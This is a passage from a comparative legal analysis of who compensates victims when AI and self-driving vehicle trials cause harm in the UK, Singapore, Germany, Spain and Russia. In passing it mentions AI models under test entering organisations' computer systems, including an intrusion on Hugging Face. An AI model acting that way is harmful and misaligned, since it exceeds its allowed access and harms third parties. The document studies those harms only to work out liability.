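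DSIT also proposed "red lines" that no pilot could relax, including safety provisions, consumer and worker protections, and fundamental rights. Consumers would keep their existing rights to redress under consumer law, contract and tort, which includes negligence. Read literally, this leaves out a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, because the pedestrian is not the company's customer. The omission is probably unintended, since bystanders depend on tort more than customers do. A bill could remove the doubt by expressly protecting third parties, as the EU AI Act does.

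A victim may keep the right to sue but find the case harder to win. Under current regulations, for example, a registered professional must take responsibility for interpreting each X-ray or CT scan. DSIT suggested that a pilot could let AI interpret scans alone. If the AI missed a tumour, the patient could not blame a radiologist for misreading the scan. The patient would have to argue that the hospital should not have relied on the AI, or that it had failed in its own duty to provide safe treatment.

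So far the government has launched only an advisory version, which began with legal services in June 2026. The Solicitors Regulation Authority and three other bodies help companies understand how existing rules apply to their products. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that legal requirements "will remain the same", and taking part does not count as regulatory approval. The first round will have around 10 to 12 participants and last up to nine months (MLex, *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment*, 2026).

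If a law firm in the scheme gives bad advice because of an experimental tool, the client can sue the firm as usual, and the firm's compulsory professional insurance should pay. Some people who aren't clients could also claim. In *White v Jones* (1995), the House of Lords let two daughters recover an inheritance they had lost because their father's solicitors were slow to draw up his new will. A court could apply the same reasoning if a firm carelessly let its software leave someone out of a will. A technology company that sells legal software directly to the public may not have to carry the same insurance.

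The government still intends to create the stronger version. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the lab would have the power to amend rules rapidly and temporarily (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026)). The government's plans for new laws, set out in the King's Speech in May, included a Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would allow live tests under relaxed rules, and the government could permanently remove some requirements if the tests succeeded, according to Pinsent Masons' *King’s Speech*. In September the government again promised powers to help businesses test technologies such as delivery robots (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)). The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December, so the lab cannot yet change any rules.

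### Financial and medical tests

The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, agrees compensation arrangements with each firm in its sandbox. When it designed the scheme in 2015, it considered making every firm repay all customer losses, including investment losses, and prove that it had enough money to do so, but preferred to set safeguards case by case. Firms must generally tell customers about the risks and any compensation before the test, and plan how to close the test down without harming customers. In early trials of digital currency money transfers, the FCA required firms to promise a full refund if the money went missing on the way.

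Customers of authorised firms can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable. A customer who lost money because of faulty automated advice may therefore receive compensation without proving negligence in court. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay. Someone who is not a customer usually cannot use either service.

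The form of relief that the FCA gives a firm can affect a customer's right to sue. Under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, individuals can sue for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules. If the FCA waives a rule for a test, the firm cannot breach that rule, so the customer loses this claim but can still sue for negligence or breach of contract. A "no enforcement action" letter is safer for customers because the rule still applies, and they can still sue under section 138D if the firm breaches it.

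AI Live Testing, the FCA's current programme with eight firms, mainly offers regulatory advice and technical help with evaluating AI. Firms that join must still follow the rules that protect their customers. If a firm's experimental software gave a customer unsuitable credit advice, the customer could still complain to the firm and then to the ombudsman.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for the doctor to review. If such a tool left out a patient's allergy and the doctor missed the mistake, the patient could sue the hospital for the doctor's carelessness. A hospital also has a "non-delegable" duty to treat its patients safely, which means it remains responsible when it entrusts the work to someone else. The patient may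 therefore not need to show that anyone used the tool carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, thinks a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes the kind of harm this duty covers. In the NHS, a state-backed indemnity scheme normally pays the compensation.

### When the motor insurer pays first

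The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gave victims of self-driving vehicles a special claim. The legal scholar James Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant development yet in UK liability law for automated vehicles.

Suppose the delivery company's van is legally an automated vehicle and hits the cyclist while driving itself. Under section 2, the van's insurer must compensate the cyclist. The cyclist has to prove that the van caused the accident and the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The Act also covers passengers. It limits compensation for property damage to £1.2 million per accident but sets no limit for injuries. The insurer can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame, for example by riding at night without lights.

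After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the company that developed the driving software, but it has to prove carelessness or a defect. If it cannot, it bears the loss. The Act moves the hardest part of the dispute from an injured individual to an insurer, which can afford engineers and may have access to the vehicle's data.

### Whether a trial vehicle counts as self-driving

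A van in an ordinary trial falls outside the 2018 Act for two reasons. First, section 1 defines an "automated vehicle" as one on the transport secretary's official list. The secretary can list only vehicles that can drive themselves safely and lawfully in at least some circumstances. A developer still testing whether its van can drive safely will struggle to show that the van qualifies.

Second, a vehicle is "driving itself" under the Act only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. In an ordinary trial, a safety operator has to monitor the van all the time, so the insurer's special liability would not apply even if the van were on the list.

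The cyclist would therefore have to sue for negligence. If the safety operator was looking at a phone, the claim should be straightforward, and the operator's employer would be liable too. Inexperience would be no excuse, since the Court of Appeal in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified one, partly because drivers must be insured. The cyclist could argue by analogy that the company should get no allowance for using experimental software. However, that case concerned a human driver, and a court might instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable care in preparing the software and the test.

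The claim is harder if the van swerved too suddenly for an attentive operator to react, but *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins* (1969) could help the cyclist. In that case, a lorry's brakes failed because of a corroded pipe, and the lorry killed a man. The House of Lords found the owners liable because they had not shown that they took all reasonable care to prevent the failure. A court could similarly expect the delivery company to explain how it had checked the software. But a company with good records might be able to do that, and the cyclist would then recover nothing from it.

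If the cyclist wins, the money should be available. The motor insurer normally has to pay a judgment for injury even if it is in dispute with the company. If the company had no insurance, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, would normally pay. Passengers in the trial can still claim even if they signed a waiver, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes waivers ineffective where motor insurance is compulsory.

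### What the 2024 Act and pilot permits add

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a fuller system for approving self-driving vehicles. Before the transport secretary authorises a vehicle, it must be able to drive legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for the way the vehicle drives and must have good financial standing. This should make it easier for an insurer to recover its money after paying a victim. Authorisation will replace the official list as the test for whether the 2018 Act applies. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

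The government decided to bring forward the part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 on passenger services so that companies could pilot driverless taxis and buses sooner. A company can apply for a permit, lasting up to five years, that exempts its service from the usual taxi, private hire and bus laws. If the service resembles a taxi, the company needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The vehicles must still have motor insurance, but the permit does not give injured people a new claim.

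A permit also does not put the vehicle on the official list. If the transport secretary has listed a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian during a pilot, its insurer must pay under the 2018 Act. If the taxi is not listed, the pedestrian has to prove negligence without a safety operator to blame, and the ordinary motor policy pays only if the pedestrian succeeds. The secretary can avoid this by listing each pilot vehicle before it carries passengers, since the Act allows the list to identify individual vehicles as well as types.

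Full authorisation from 2027 will not help a cyclist injured in an ordinary trial. Developers will still have to test new vehicles with safety operators before they can apply for authorisation, and people injured in those tests will still have to prove fault. People injured by a company's least proven vehicles will therefore have the weakest rights.

### Negligence and unreleased software

For harm outside road traffic, the best guide to negligence is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published this legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in July 2026. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but few AI cases have reached the English courts, so judges are likely to take it seriously.

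The Taskforce sees no need for a new kind of liability. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, someone who creates a source of danger, or continues to control software through updates, may owe a duty of care even to people it has no contract with. A developer running a live test often does both. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that failing to test an AI system's outputs can itself be negligent. A company that gives software to real users without first trying it in a laboratory would therefore find a negligence claim harder to defend.

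AI is not a legal person in English law, so it cannot be liable itself, and a company cannot be liable for it in the way an employer is liable for an employee. The claimant has to identify something that a person or company did wrong. Still, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable (Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

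The exception for unforeseeable acts will often be narrow during a test, because the test plan shows what the company was worried about. A developer that tests whether its agent makes unauthorised payments can hardly claim that such a payment was unforeseeable. A company could avoid creating this evidence by not writing down its concerns, but the lack of a risk assessment would help the claimant prove carelessness.

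The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have stopped the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for its developer to be liable. If a fraudster used the trial version of a chatbot to write convincing emails, for example, the victims would probably have no claim against the developer. They would have a better claim if the developer had noticed the fraud during the test and left the account open.

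A court can also reduce the damages of someone who was partly at fault. The Taskforce gives the example of a user who fails to intervene after errors first appear. An enrolled participant who ignored instructions could have their damages reduced for this reason, but not a bystander who never received any instructions. A business cannot use its terms or a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a participant who signed a disclaimer can still sue over such an injury.

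Negligence law is much less useful to organisations whose computers a model enters during a test. If the AI Security Institute's exercise in July 2026 had harmed the organisations that its models acted against, they could have sued the government, which is liable for its staff's negligence under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. But English courts, like Californian ones, rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss. An organisation that spent money investigating an intrusion but suffered no property damage would have a weak claim.

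### Why strict product liability rarely covers a test

Suppose a company carefully tests a health chatbot on a small group of users, and it gives one of them dangerous advice that nobody could have predicted. The company was not negligent, so the user has no claim in negligence. The Taskforce accepts that in such cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)), which means the victim bears the loss.

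Strict product liability could fill this gap, but the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. It therefore covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a van or a medical scanner, and not software on its own. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, mentioned this limit when he discussed possible gaps in liability with the Law Gazette. He considers the problem of proving causation more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways to deal with it. The lack of strict liability for software is a more serious gap for people harmed in tests, because even a careful test may reveal a fault by hurting someone.

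The Act can also exclude a test of a physical product, because a producer has a defence if it never supplied the product to anyone else. A company that develops a van and runs the trial itself can use this defence against the cyclist, but it loses the defence if it sells, hires or even lends the van to a separate delivery company. The cyclist could cite the EU court's broad reading of "put into circulation" in *Veedfald*, the case of the ruined kidney, but the Act's reference to supply "to another" leaves less room for that argument. The new EU Directive is more favourable to the cyclist because a product's first use in a commercial activity can be enough.

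The Act also includes a development-risk defence, which applies if, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court denied the defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which bags were infected. The developer of a driving system known to misjudge cyclists occasionally could be denied the defence for the same reason, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

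### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, began a review of product liability in December 2025. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026 and is consulting on them until 14 January 2027.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating software and AI systems as products, even when companies supply them only online, through downloads or other digital delivery. The user harmed by the health chatbot could then claim without proving negligence if the chatbot was defective. A court could presume a defect if the claimant found it exceptionally difficult to prove one, although the company could rebut the presumption. The paper also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm, and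 compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, which would help someone whose files an experimental agent had deleted.

These changes would help users of trial software more than the cyclist. The wider definition of supply concerns how a product reaches other people, so it would not obviously cover a van that its developer kept and tested itself. The Commission also proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so the developer could probably still argue that it never supplied the van. Counting first use in a commercial activity as supply, as the EU does, would solve this problem.

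The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass legislation. Northern Ireland was due to adopt the new EU Directive sooner, by 9 December 2026, because it still follows some EU product rules (CMS's *Product Liability reform*). Someone harmed by a software trial in Belfast could soon have a strict liability claim that someone harmed by the same trial in London would not have.

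Parliamentary committees want the government to deal with liability for AI more broadly. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, because those organisations often have less money and less ability to prevent harm. In a live test, a developer could do this through a contract requiring the delivery company to cover any claims. The cyclist could still sue the developer, but the delivery company could end up paying for a software fault it had no means of finding. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, alongside the lack of enforceable rules on containing models during development.

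The government made a narrower commitment in its October 2026 budget, promising to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology. Martin (2026) notes in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that ministers have not decided whether to create a right to compensation or only new duties for software companies. A right to compensation could help organisations hacked by a model during testing if the right covered the cost of investigating the intrusion and applied to the model's developer as well as the maker of the insecure software.

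## Who pays when a test goes wrong in Singapore?

Singapore has a law on testing automated vehicles but none on testing other kinds of AI. A company that tests a vehicle on the road must have liability insurance or, if it cannot get any, deposit at least S$1.5 million. The victim normally has to prove that someone was careless, and Singapore has no general strict product liability. The government plans a new law for 2027 that could let people injured by automated vehicles claim without proving fault.

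### Permission to test on the road

Parliament set up the scheme in 2017 by adding sections 6C to 6E to the *Road Traffic Act 1961* (Singapore Statutes Online). Section 6C lets the transport minister make rules for trials, and section 6D lets those rules exempt participants from parts of the Act and of four other laws. One of those four laws makes motor insurance compulsory, so the minister could in principle exempt a trial from that requirement.

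The minister has used this power sparingly. The exemptions in Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* appear to cover only vehicle registration and tax, not the rules for drivers. The Rules do not release a company from compensating the people it harms.

A company needs authorisation from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the agency that regulates road transport, before it switches on a vehicle's autonomous system on any road. It may have to explain the trial's aims and supply documents stating that the vehicle is safe to use in the trial. The LTA can restrict the trial to certain areas, ban passengers and require a safety operator. Shuttles for Punggol, a residential district in the north-east, had to pass a closed-circuit test first, according to the LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*. They could then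 use public roads with a safety operator always on board but no passengers.

Section 6E makes it an offence to obstruct the trial without a reasonable excuse, punishable by a fine of up to S$5,000. A cyclist who deliberately blocked the delivery company's van could commit this offence, but one who hit it by accident should have a defence.

### Insurance, evidence and the safety operator

The company's insurance must cover death, injury and property damage for the whole trial. Singapore's ordinary motor insurance law requires cover only for death and injury, so people are better protected when a test vehicle damages their property than when an ordinary vehicle does.

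Applicants used to struggle to find insurers, according to HSF Kramer's *Singapore's autonomous vehicle vision takes shape* (2025). If a company has made reasonable efforts to get insurance and failed, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) can accept a deposit of at least S$1.5 million instead. The LTA may use the money to pay a court award or an agreed settlement, and the company must then top it up within 14 days. The deposit does not limit what the company owes, but someone who needed lifelong care could be owed far more than the deposit and would depend on the company's other assets for the rest.

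Every test vehicle must carry a data recorder that runs whenever the vehicle is in use. The recorder must capture the vehicle's position and speed, its sensor data, and video from inside and outside. It must also record whether a human or the software was in control, and each time the operator overrode the system. Editing this information is an offence.

The company must keep the recordings for at least three years. That is the usual time limit for suing over an injury, but the limit for damaged property is normally six years, so the company could lawfully delete the evidence while the victim still has time to sue. The Rules give the LTA, but not the victim, access to the data, so the victim would have to ask the company or a court for it.

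The company must also report malfunctions and accidents to the LTA. It must keep the autonomous system "functioning properly" at all times so that it causes no harm. On a literal reading, a company breaches this duty whenever its software fails and hurts someone, however careful the company was. But the fine for a first offence is at most S$2,000, and Singapore courts let people sue over a breached statutory duty only if Parliament intended them to. The cyclist would probably have to use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

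Under the Rules, the conditions of each authorisation set the safety operator's duties. Companies must submit plans that cover when the operator should take over or brake and how to respond to an incident, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026). The Land Transport Authority (LTA) and a university testing centre evaluate the plans before a vehicle goes on the road. For trials on public paths, the LTA expects the operator to watch the vehicle and its surroundings and avoid unrelated tasks. A detailed plan helps a victim because a court can compare it with what the operator did.

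### How insurers settle claims today

Vehicles under test come under Singapore's ordinary fault-based motor insurance. According to Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, insurers base payouts on the State Courts' Motor Accident Guide or the Barometer of Liability Agreement. Both suggest how to divide blame in common types of collision.

These guides are based on the position and movement of the vehicles, so if the delivery company's van ran into the back of a stationary car, the insurers could settle without asking whether a human or the software was driving. The guides are less useful if the van swerved for no visible reason and hit the cyclist. The cyclist would then have to rely on negligence law, which HSF Kramer notes Singapore's courts have not yet applied to automated vehicles.

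As in the UK, the cyclist has to identify a mistake by a person or company, such as the safety operator, the developer, the company that maintained the sensors or the one that chose the route. An employer's liability for its staff does not usually extend to independent contractors. In *Ng Huat Seng v Munib Mohammad Madni* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that homeowners were not liable for their demolition contractor's carelessness. So if another firm wrote the driving software, the cyclist could not simply sue the delivery company for that firm's mistakes.

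A court can infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen if the people in control had taken proper care. This may help the cyclist if the van mounted the pavement in clear weather. It helps less if the company produces records of thorough testing, because even carefully tested software sometimes makes errors.

### The Punggol accident

On 17 January 2026, a self-driving shuttle on a road test in Punggol hit a road divider. ComfortDelGro, a Singapore transport company, was operating it with Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of driving software. The shuttle had no passengers and nobody was hurt, according to Mothership's *Self-driving shuttle hits road divider in Punggol while doing road tests* (2026).

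The Land Transport Authority (LTA) reviewed the accident with ComfortDelGro and published the findings twelve days later in *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026). The shuttle had detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer saw no obvious reason for this and took over, which switched off the autonomous mode. The officer could not complete the manoeuvre in time. A simulation suggested that the shuttle would probably have completed it safely if the officer had not intervened.

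Suppose the shuttle had hit a cyclist instead. The findings point to the officer, but a court might not find the officer careless. Judges make allowances for people reacting in an emergency, and a safety officer's job is to step in when the vehicle does something unexpected. The software may not have been at fault either, since the LTA concluded that the shuttle had changed lanes correctly. The cyclist could lose claims against both the officer's employer and the developer, even though the shuttle caused the injury.

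The cyclist's best argument would probably be that ComfortDelGro had not prepared the officer properly. After the accident, the LTA and the company reviewed their procedures for handovers and for when the officer should intervene. This suggests the earlier procedures could have been better, but it does not prove they were careless.

The cyclist might also distrust the simulation, because ComfortDelGro took part in the review and would be defending itself against the claim. The LTA normally investigates accidents with the Traffic Police and the fleet operators, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks*. Operators understand their vehicles best, but a victim may need an independent engineer to check the operator's account.

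### Who would be responsible under the 2026 proposals

The Ministry of Transport consulted on a new law for autonomous vehicles between 4 May and 30 June 2026. It identified four main actors: the company in charge of the technology, the fleet operator, the safety operator on board and the remote operator. The liability rules would apply to both testing and commercial service, according to its *Launch of Public Consultation on Singapore's Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

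During testing, the safety operator could be prosecuted under existing traffic law for failing to respond properly to a prompt from the vehicle. This includes not taking control within a reasonable time, according to Hamzah (2026) in *AVs on Singapore roads*. Once a service is fully commercial, responsibility would shift towards the companies. The technology company would need a licence, the fleet operator would be responsible for maintenance and software updates, and either could lose its licence for breaking the rules.

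The reason for the shift is that individuals have less control as vehicles become more autonomous. But a safety operator also has little control over how the software behaves during a test, when it is least reliable. It is also unclear how the proposal would treat an officer who intervened without being prompted by the vehicle. This may have happened in the Punggol accident, since the LTA's account does not mention any prompt from the shuttle.

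These proposals mainly concern offences and licences. For compensation, the ministry set out three options:

- Option A would keep the present system but require the automated vehicle's insurer to pay within a set time if nobody disputed the claim.
- Option B would require the insurer to pay in full if the automated vehicle caused the accident, and then to recover the money from anyone else at fault.
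- Option C would require the insurer to pay in every case, with no right to recover the money.

Option A would do little for the cyclist in a difficult case, because a company that denied fault could still force the dispute into court. The ministry objects that Option C could encourage carelessness and make vehicles too expensive to insure. According to Hamzah, it also worries that drivers might deliberately collide with automated vehicles if compensation were easier to get than after a collision with an ordinary one. False or exaggerated claims are a more realistic danger, since few people would risk injury for a payout.

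Option B resembles the UK's model, in which the insurer pays first. The ministry accepts that the option could raise premiums if insurers struggled to recover their money, but thinks more generous treatment of victims could be justified while the technology is new.

Lawyers at a discussion organised by the Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a membership body for the legal profession, mostly preferred Option B. The specialists in injury and insurance law wanted victims to claim from a single insured company, preferably the fleet operator, and to prove only that the vehicle had injured them. They opposed letting companies insure themselves, because a foreign firm could set up an underfunded local subsidiary and then close it. They also thought insurers should have to pay even if a software defect or a hacker caused the injury. The Academy published these views without adopting them.

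The same specialists wanted to keep a fault-based system. Victims could still claim without proving fault if fault mattered only when the insurer tried to recover its money. The new law would need to make this clear, or an insurer could argue that the cyclist had to prove who was at fault.

It would also need to define when an automated vehicle "caused" an accident. The Punggol shuttle was under manual control when it hit the divider. If Option B applied only while the software was driving, a cyclist hit by the shuttle at that moment would still have to prove negligence.

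### What has happened since the consultation closed

The ministry does not appear to have chosen an option by early December. On 7 October, Baey Yam Keng, a minister of state for transport, said the government aimed to introduce the law in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Pemerintah sasar perkenal undang-undang kenderaan berautonomi pada 2027* (2026). The present scheme expires on 24 August 2027. If the new law is not in force by then, Parliament will have to extend the scheme a second time to keep a legal basis for trials.

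Testing has meanwhile expanded. Singapore's 30 approved vehicles travelled about 189,300 kilometres in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). The LTA's first report, published on 4 December, covered seven incidents since July and found the automated vehicles not at fault in two. Two incidents involved breaches of traffic rules, according to Lim's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026). In November the LTA made the ride-hailing company Grab pause some testing after a near miss with a schoolgirl in Punggol, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026).

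Xinhua reports that no automated vehicle in Singapore has been in a traffic accident that injured anyone, so no injury claim has yet tested the law.

### Sandboxes for other kinds of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has run a sandbox for financial technology since 2016. Under its guidelines, MAS can relax some of its own requirements, such as those on minimum capital and management experience. It keeps others in place, including those on customers' money and confidential information. A firm must tell customers that the service is in a sandbox and explain the main risks. It must also meet its existing obligations to them before it leaves the sandbox.

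MAS cannot use the sandbox to cancel a customer's claim in contract or negligence, but relaxing a capital requirement can leave the firm less able to pay that claim. The guidelines focus mainly on customers, so anyone else harmed would have to rely on the general law.

By contrast, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the government launched in 2025, pairs companies that use generative AI with specialists who test their applications for faults such as leaked data. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates technology and media, runs it with its AI Verify Foundation. The scheme offers technical help and has no statute that could change what a company owes to victims, although either side in a lawsuit could use its test reports as evidence.

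### What a victim must prove without a vehicle law

Singapore did not adopt the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 and has no general strict product liability law of its own. Someone injured by an experimental health chatbot would normally sue for negligence or breach of contract.

In negligence, the victim must first show that the company owed a duty of care. Under the Court of Appeal's test in *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2007), the harm must have been foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must have been close enough, and no public policy reason may outweigh the duty. The victim must then prove carelessness and causation, as elsewhere. A company that gives health advice directly to users would find it hard to deny a duty, so the dispute would probably be about whether its testing was good enough.

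Singapore courts may be more willing than those in England or California to compensate purely financial loss, because they apply the same *Spandeck* test to every kind of harm. In *NTUC Foodfare v SIA Engineering* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted that a company owed a duty of care to an airport café that lost business after one of the company's vehicles damaged the building. An organisation that had to investigate an intrusion by a model under test, as Hugging Face did, could therefore argue for compensation. It would still have to show a close enough relationship with the developer, which is difficult if the two had no dealings before the intrusion.

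A customer with a contract may not need to prove carelessness. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal held that the exchange broke its contract with the trader by reversing the trades, even though software had made them on both sides. A firm testing an AI agent could likewise be bound by a bad deal. However, the programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the court did not decide how the law should treat systems whose behaviour their programmers cannot predict.

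As in the UK, a contract cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but it can exclude liability for other losses if the term is reasonable. A court might well consider a modest limit on liability reasonable for a free trial that the company clearly described as experimental.

The Academy's Law Reform Committee compared negligence, product liability and no-fault compensation in a 2020 report on autonomous cars, and found difficulties with all three. Under product liability, for example, a victim would still have to prove that complex software was defective. The 2027 law could solve this problem for people injured by vehicles by making one insured company pay first, but the government has not proposed anything similar for people harmed by other AI systems.

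## How would the same accident be settled under the four laws?

This section applies the four laws to two invented cases. In the first, a transport company is running an approved trial of a driverless shuttle that it bought from a developer. The shuttle hits a passer-by, whose injuries cost 200,000 in local currency. A software flaw that nobody had found causes the accident, and the safety operator is attentive but cannot stop the shuttle in time. In the second, a financial firm is testing an AI adviser under a regulator's supervision. The software recommends a risky fund to a customer who wanted a safe place for retirement savings, and the customer loses 20,000.

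The passer-by would almost certainly get compensation in Germany and Russia, would have an uncertain claim in the UK, and could easily get nothing in Singapore. The customer is best protected in the UK. EU law leaves most of these questions to member states, so the EU examples use German law for the shuttle and Spain's financial sandbox law for the adviser.

| Case | Claim against | What the victim must prove | Who pays first | Who bears the cost in the end | If the tester is insolvent |
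|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, EU (Germany) | Transport company or its motor insurer | The shuttle caused the injury | Motor insurer | Motor insurer, unless it recovers from the developer | Motor insurer still pays |
| Shuttle, Russia | Transport company or its insurer | The shuttle caused the injury | Insurer, with the company paying any shortfall | Insurer and company, unless they recover from the developer | Insurer still pays |
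| Shuttle, UK | Transport company or developer | Carelessness, or a defect if suing the developer | Nobody until the passer-by proves the claim or the other side settles | Possibly the passer-by | Motor insurer or industry fund pays if the company was careless |
| Shuttle, Singapore | Transport company or developer | Carelessness | Nobody until the passer-by proves the claim or the other side settles | Probably the passer-by | Insurer, deposit or industry fund pays if the company was careless |
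| Adviser, EU (Spain) | Financial firm | A ground listed in the sandbox law, and a loss that the test protocol covers | Firm or its guarantor | Firm or its insurer | Guarantee pays up to its limit |
| Adviser, Russia | Financial firm | The firm performed the contract badly and caused the loss | Firm, or possibly its insurer | Firm, or possibly its insurer | Customer may recover little |
| Adviser, UK | Financial firm | Unsuitable advice caused the loss | Firm | Firm or its insurer | Compensation scheme pays eligible claims |
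| Adviser, Singapore | Financial firm | Breach of contract, carelessness or a breach of financial advice law | Firm | Firm or its insurer | Customer depends on any insurance and the firm's remaining assets |

### Why the passer-by does better in Germany and Russia

In Germany, the company is strictly liable as the shuttle's keeper, even though the operator was attentive and the flaw was unknown. The passer-by can claim directly from the company's motor insurer.

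Those facts matter only when the insurer tries to recover its money. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that German traffic law does not directly cover manufacturers. Legislators expected motor insurers to pay victims and then pursue the manufacturer under product liability law if the driving system was defective. The shuttle's developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw, which is harder than proving that nobody had. If the developer succeeded, the insurer would bear the loss and could recoup it through higher premiums.

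The Russian passer-by also has a strict liability claim. The 200,000 roubles claimed are worth a small fraction of 200,000 euros and fall within the usual limit of compulsory motor insurance for injuries. If the company had illegally failed to insure the shuttle, the Russian motor insurers' union would normally compensate the passer-by. But the union does not cover slow shuttles that are exempt from motor insurance, so the passer-by would then depend on the insurance that the experimental regime requires. If that insurance also failed and the company went bankrupt, the injury claim would rank ahead of ordinary debts.

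In the UK and Singapore, the passer-by loses the easiest claim, the one against the operator, because the operator was paying attention. The passer-by has to argue instead that the company or the developer should have found the flaw before the shuttle went on the road. Good testing records could defeat that argument.

The UK passer-by can also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 because the developer supplied the shuttle to a separate company. The Act makes the developer liable for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness, although the developer could use the development-risk defence. Singapore has no equivalent law, but Option B in its 2026 consultation would give the passer-by a claim against the insurer.

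In Singapore, the compulsory insurance might not cover a successful claim. Under the Road Traffic Act (Singapore Statutes Online), the policy must cover the vehicle's owner and any authorised driver or operator, but it need not cover the developer. If the developer alone was careless, the passer-by would depend on the developer's own insurance or assets. The same problem could arise in the UK if the passer-by won only the product liability claim.

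If the transport company was careless and is insolvent, the Singapore passer-by is better protected. The Singapore High Court explained in *Lim Chai Hing v Motor Insurers' Bureau of Singapore and others* (2026) that a motor insurer must pay a judgment for injury against an insured person even if it was entitled to cancel the policy. If there was no valid policy or the insurer cannot pay, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, pays victims who meet its conditions.

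The trial judge in *Lim* held that an injured man had lost his claim against the bureau because he had not met one of those conditions. The man had won about S$142,000 from the driver of a rental car whose policy did not cover that driver. The insurer asked him to sue two rental companies as well, and he refused on his lawyers' advice.

### Why the customer does better in the UK

The UK customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service instead of a court, and if the firm has collapsed, £20,000 is well within the limit of the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. The UK therefore protects someone who loses savings in a test more reliably than someone injured by a test vehicle.

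Spain's sandbox law makes the firm liable for technical failures as well as carelessness, but not for losses from market fluctuations, as the test protocol defines them (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020). The customer's loss came from a fall in the fund's price, so the firm could call it a market loss. The customer would reply that a suitable recommendation would have avoided the fund. The outcome depends partly on the protocol, which the firm and the supervisor negotiate without the customer.

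The firm could also deny that there was a technical failure if the software ran as designed but gave poor advice. The customer would then have to show that the firm was careless, breached the protocol or did not disclose a risk. If the customer wins, the compulsory guarantee makes payment more likely even if the firm is insolvent. The scheme is still in use, and the authorities published the call for its twelfth group of projects, *Resolución de convocatoria de la 12a cohorte* (2026), in September.

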